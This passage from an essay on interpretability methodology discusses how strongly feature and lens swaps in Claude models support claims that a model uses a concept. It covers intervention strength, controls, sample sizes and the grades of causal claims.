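where α is the strength. For example, if the state contains 5 units of France and 1 of China, a swap with α = 1 leaves 1 unit of France and 5 of China. Doubling the strength gives −3 and 9.

The researchers applied the same swap to prompts such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak", at every position and across a band of middle layers. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave China's capital, language and continent. They then ran 192 swaps with four countries, four months, four animals and four number words, and asked four questions about each category. They counted a swap as successful if the predicted answer became the model's top choice.

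| Concepts swapped | Successes at α = 1 |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals | 34 of 96 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |
| All | 76 of 192 |

At double strength, 101 of the 192 swaps succeeded. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer.

Another set of prompts requires an intermediate step, as the Dallas prompt does. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and a swap from "spider" to "ant" changes the answer to "6". Across 50 such prompts, swapping the unstated concept produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

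### Why the strength matters

A strong enough intervention can produce "Sacramento" even if the model barely relies on its Texas features. Suppose that these features ordinarily add t to the logit of "Austin" and that the shortcut from Dallas adds d. A researcher sets the Texas features to −m times their original value, and activates the California features at n times the level that would add t to "Sacramento". If the effects simply add up, "Austin" receives d − mt and "Sacramento" receives nt. "Sacramento" therefore wins if (m + n)t is greater than d, or equivalently if

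t / (t + d) > 1 / (1 + m + n)

The left side is the share of the ordinary support for "Austin" that comes from the Texas features. If the researcher removes these features and adds California at ordinary strength, m is 0 and n is 1, so a success implies a share above one half. With m = 1 and n = 2, it implies only a share above one quarter. With m = 4 and n = 5, a share just above one tenth is enough.

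A lens swap with α = 1 corresponds to the first case if the state initially has no China component, and a swap with α = 2 corresponds to the second. So the extra successes at double strength are weaker evidence that the model normally depends on the concept. The formula is only a rough guide, because effects in a network don't simply add up. A failure at ordinary strength is also ambiguous, because the lens direction may capture only part of the concept.

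### Different sources for the same concept

The California features came from a prompt about Oakland. Prompts about San Diego, Fresno or beaches might activate a somewhat different group. Lindsey and colleagues found a Texas feature that responds to texts about law and government in Texas. If the California group included a similar feature, that feature might raise the probability of "Sacramento" more than other California features would. Testing for this problem requires taking California features from different prompts, which the swaps to other places didn't do because they changed the place instead.

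A lens swap takes its direction from the lens and its amount from the base state, so it has no source input to vary. This avoids the problem that two sentences about China may have different effects, but the direction may not match the states that ordinary sentences about China produce.

Gurnee and colleagues addressed this by building directions from ordinary states. For each unstated concept, they averaged the states from prompts that hinted at it in different ways and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split the result into a part made of at most 25 lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the first part produced the predicted answer on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 60% for the original lens directions. So the result doesn't depend on finding the concept with the lens, although some of the individual sources in an average could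 still have the opposite effect.

### What else the swaps changed

After California features replaced the Texas features, the model still named a state capital, so the swap hadn't destroyed the request for one. But the model would also answer "Sacramento" if the California features mainly promoted that word. Lindsey and colleagues found separate features for saying "Sacramento", though their analysis of the Dallas prompt showed that the Texas features also promote "Austin" without going through the features for saying it. Using the same California features in a question about the state's largest city would help rule out this explanation, because the answer should then be "Los Angeles".

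The lens swap has a similar problem. If the directions for "China" and "Beijing" overlap, adding China also adds some Beijing.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer itself, at different depths. If changing "spider" to "ant" worked only by adding some of the answer, "6", both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is good evidence that the model still had to work out the answer after the swap.

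The swap doesn't show that the concept was "ant", because "insect" would also lead to "6". The country swaps are better evidence of a specific concept, since "Asian country" would explain the continent but not "Beijing".

A swap can also change some uses of a concept and leave others the same. In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question. When asked to name the language, the model said "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. Results were similar across eight passages. The swapped direction therefore controls answers to questions about the language but not the language of the continuation, so "the language of the passage" would be too broad a name for it.

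### Ordinary states and ordinary effects

A transcoder feature is normally zero when inactive and positive when active. Clamping the Texas features to negative values therefore takes them outside their normal range, and later layers may respond in ways that don't occur on real prompts. Setting the features to zero would avoid this particular problem.

A lens swap at α = 1 keeps the amounts closer to ordinary ones, but the combination it produces is unusual. Gurnee and colleagues found that lens directions typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in whole concept vectors, so much of the state's information about France may remain after a swap from France to China.

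The researchers' experiment with averaged states suggests that the swap still works through a route the model ordinarily uses. Swapping only the remainder, which contains most of the variance, produced the predicted answer on 28% of prompts. When they repeated the swap but held the relevant lens directions at their original values, the figure fell to 6%. Most of the remainder's effect therefore passed through the lens directions, even though the researchers hadn't changed those directly. This is evidence against a pathway that only lens swaps can activate, but it doesn't rule out every hidden pathway, because swapping the remainder also altered the model's states.

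The published results record only which answer ranked first, so they don't show whether the swaps had a larger effect than copying the whole state would. The lens swap acts at every position, and copying the whole state at every position is equivalent to an ordinary run on "the capital of China is", provided that the two prompts have the same number of tokens. A researcher could test for a larger effect by comparing the logit difference in that run with the one after the lens swap.

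For the Texas experiment, the reference has to cover several layers, because each transcoder feature can contribute to many of them. The researcher could copy Claude's actual MLP outputs from the Oakland run at the same layers and positions. This would also copy information about Oakland, so it wouldn't isolate California, but it would show how strongly those layers ordinarily favour "Sacramento".

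### How much freedom the researchers had

With 30 million features, researchers might be able to find a group that produces almost any answer they want. Lindsey and colleagues limited this freedom by labelling and grouping the features before measuring the effects of interventions. This is an important safeguard, but they still had to choose the interventions' strength and layers.

The lens leaves researchers less choice of direction. It has one direction per token in each layer, and researchers compute these directions without using the answers that the swaps should produce. If the direction for "ant" makes the model say "6", it has therefore passed a test it was not fitted to, whereas distributed alignment search fits its direction to that answer.

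The lens can miss concepts. For example, it has no single direction for a name that spans several tokens, such as "Tchaikovsky". All 48 number swaps failed, which could mean that the model handles small numbers in some other way, or that its representation of "three" differs from the lens direction for that word.

### Random directions and untrained networks

Random directions are a common but weak control. In a state of 4,096 numbers, one random direction accounts for an average of 1/4,096 of the squared difference between two states. Swapping along it will rarely change an answer, so a fair control has to change the state by as much as the concept swap does.

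Gurnee and colleagues did this in an experiment where the model thought of an item, such as a sport, and then named it. They swapped the item for another and scaled all the changes to the same size. Swapping along lens directions brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. Using the lens part of an independently measured concept vector did so in 59%, and using the rest of that vector did so in only 5%. The rest of the vector is a stricter control than a random direction because it carries most of the concept's variance.

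Even so, this test favours the lens, because the lens's directions are defined by their tendency to make the model say particular words. The prompts with an unstated concept are a fairer test, because the expected answer differs from the swapped word. The gap was smaller on those prompts (61% against 28%).

Researchers can use untrained networks to test a different explanation, that the method would find the same structure in any network. This test matters most when they fit directions to the desired outputs, because a flexible map can then succeed even in a network with random weights. Lens directions aren't fitted this way, and an untrained network has no information about capitals for a swap to exploit. We should therefore expect lens swaps to fail there, and their failure would tell us little. A more useful test would use a trained model that can name the capitals of Texas and California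 but can't answer the question about Dallas. If the swap still produced "Sacramento" in that model, its success would not be evidence that a model ordinarily takes both steps.

Researchers could also use an untrained network to test the labels on the Texas features. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, note that automatically written descriptions of features can score well even on random structure. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that a feature represents Texas, although the output "Sacramento" is harder to explain by random structure.

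### Evidence from uninterrupted runs

To show that the model depends on a state, a researcher also needs to know what that state does when nobody intervenes. The Texas features were active on the ordinary Dallas prompt, and the California features were active on the Oakland prompt. The lens likewise showed "spider" in the middle layers on the prompt about webs, although that prompt doesn't contain the word.

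Gurnee and colleagues also found that swaps worked best when the original concept was strongly present. Countries were the most strongly present and number words the least. We would expect this if the model uses these directions, but it also follows partly from the formula for the swap. The size of the change is proportional to c_F − c_C, so swapping out a concept that is barely present changes the activations only slightly. Repeating the swaps with changes of equal size would separate the two explanations.

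A lens direction doesn't always vary with the property it seems to name. When the researchers asked the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens, but a separate probe for the code's actual language, with the lens directions removed, hardly changed. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense strongly activated a probe for tense, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. The lens seems to show what the model is ready to talk about, which may differ from the text's actual properties.

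If the model ordinarily works out the state before naming its capital, that step should also help to explain its mistakes. For example, if it wrongly gives "Sacramento" as the capital of the state containing El Paso, its California features should be active on that prompt, and replacing them with Texas features should correct the answer to "Austin." Researchers could test this on a large set of errors.

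One example from Gurnee and colleagues gives some evidence for this. They told a model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and they wrote the start of its reply, which claimed to have detected one. Although they had implanted nothing, the model's most likely answer was "elephant". The lens had already shown "elephant" while the model was processing the prompt. When they added other concepts at that stage, the model's answer usually changed to those concepts.

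Removing a state is a further test. Inhibiting the Dallas features changed the model's answer, but inhibition gave those features negative values, which does more than remove them. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. At the strongest setting, which covered the most layers, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell to near zero, while simple classification was almost unaffected. This shows that the model needs the lens directions to answer the questions with an unstated step, but not that it needs "spider" in particular.

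The researchers also removed single concepts. The model read a sentence that hinted at France, such as one mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and had to name either the country described or a different one. Removing "France" in the earlier part of the middle layers barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Suppressing another country by the same amount had a much smaller effect. On these 63 test items, the early state was therefore important for avoiding the concept but not for naming it. Someone who tested only naming might have concluded that the model didn't use the state at all.

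### How many swaps, and on which inputs

One successful swap shows that the intervention can work, but gives little evidence of how often it would. If the Dallas prompt had been chosen at random, its one success would support, at 95% confidence, only a success rate above 5%. Supporting a rate above 90% would take 29 successes in a row. But the prompt was selected as a success, so even the 5% bound doesn't apply.

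Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, asks researchers to state two things before reporting an average: the inputs it covers and how they choose the interventions. If they fix the number of swaps in advance and sample them independently, the number needed for a margin of error ε is at least

log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where δ is the accepted chance of error and the logarithm is natural. A margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence requires 738 swaps. With 192 swaps, the margin is about 10 points, so a success rate of 76 in 192 would give an interval of 30% to 49%.

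That interval is too narrow because the swaps were not independent. All 48 country swaps used the same four countries, so they are much stronger evidence about those countries than about countries in general. The overall figure of 40% also depends on giving equal weight to four categories. It would have been 88% with only countries and zero with only number words.

Researchers who check the results along the way and can stop whenever the score looks good need a wider interval, one that remains valid at every possible stopping point. With the simplest method Asiaee describes, this roughly doubles the margin at 192 swaps, to 20 points. Methods that account for how much the scores vary can require far fewer runs. In one test on images of handwritten digits, such a method needed 64 runs to establish that a simplified network matched the original more than 90% of the time, compared with 1,141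 for the simpler method.

The same test shows why the choice of interventions matters. The simplified network matched the original about 99% of the time when each internal unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was 50%. Neither figure is the network's accuracy under swaps in general. Asiaee also stresses that a precise estimate doesn't establish that the explanation is right. For example, if every question is about capitals, even a thousand swaps can't distinguish "China" from "Beijing".

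### Which claim the evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues sort claims using Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The first rung concerns associations, the second the effects of interventions, and the third what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable there. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the intervention works under the tested conditions, but this doesn't show that the researcher has found the mechanism of refusal or that the effect extends to new kinds of prompt.

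They consider claims on the third rung largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a fully specified change to one run of a network, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the change. We know that Claude answers "Sacramento" under Lindsey and colleagues' intervention. It is harder to establish what the model would have said if it had taken Dallas to be in California, because many changes to its state might fit that description.

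Joshi and colleagues add that what researchers can learn about a model depends on the kinds of test they run. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. The table lists the evidence needed for each of the four grades of claim about a state, with a separate row for identifying the concept.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence from the two cases |
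|---|---|---|
| Information: the state carries the concept | The state predicts the concept on new, ordinary inputs | Texas features are active for Dallas and California features for Oakland; the lens shows "spider" before any swap |
| Effect: changing the state changes the answer | A swap of stated strength; for a success rate, also a suitable sample of inputs | "Sacramento" on a selected prompt; 76 of 192 lens swaps at ordinary strength |
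| Dependence: ordinary answers rely on the state | Removal harms the answers as predicted, and swaps work at ordinary strength through ordinary pathways; the state helps to explain errors | Inhibiting Dallas changes the answer; removing "France" early impairs avoiding it but not naming it |
| Identity: the state carries this concept and not a rival | Inputs on which the rivals predict different answers, several sources for each value, and a map fixed beforehand | One swap changes the capital, language and continent; intermediate swaps act earlier than answer swaps |
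| Generality: the state plays the same role elsewhere | Success on new wordings, tasks and formats chosen in advance | Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changes answers about the language but not the language in which the model continues the text |
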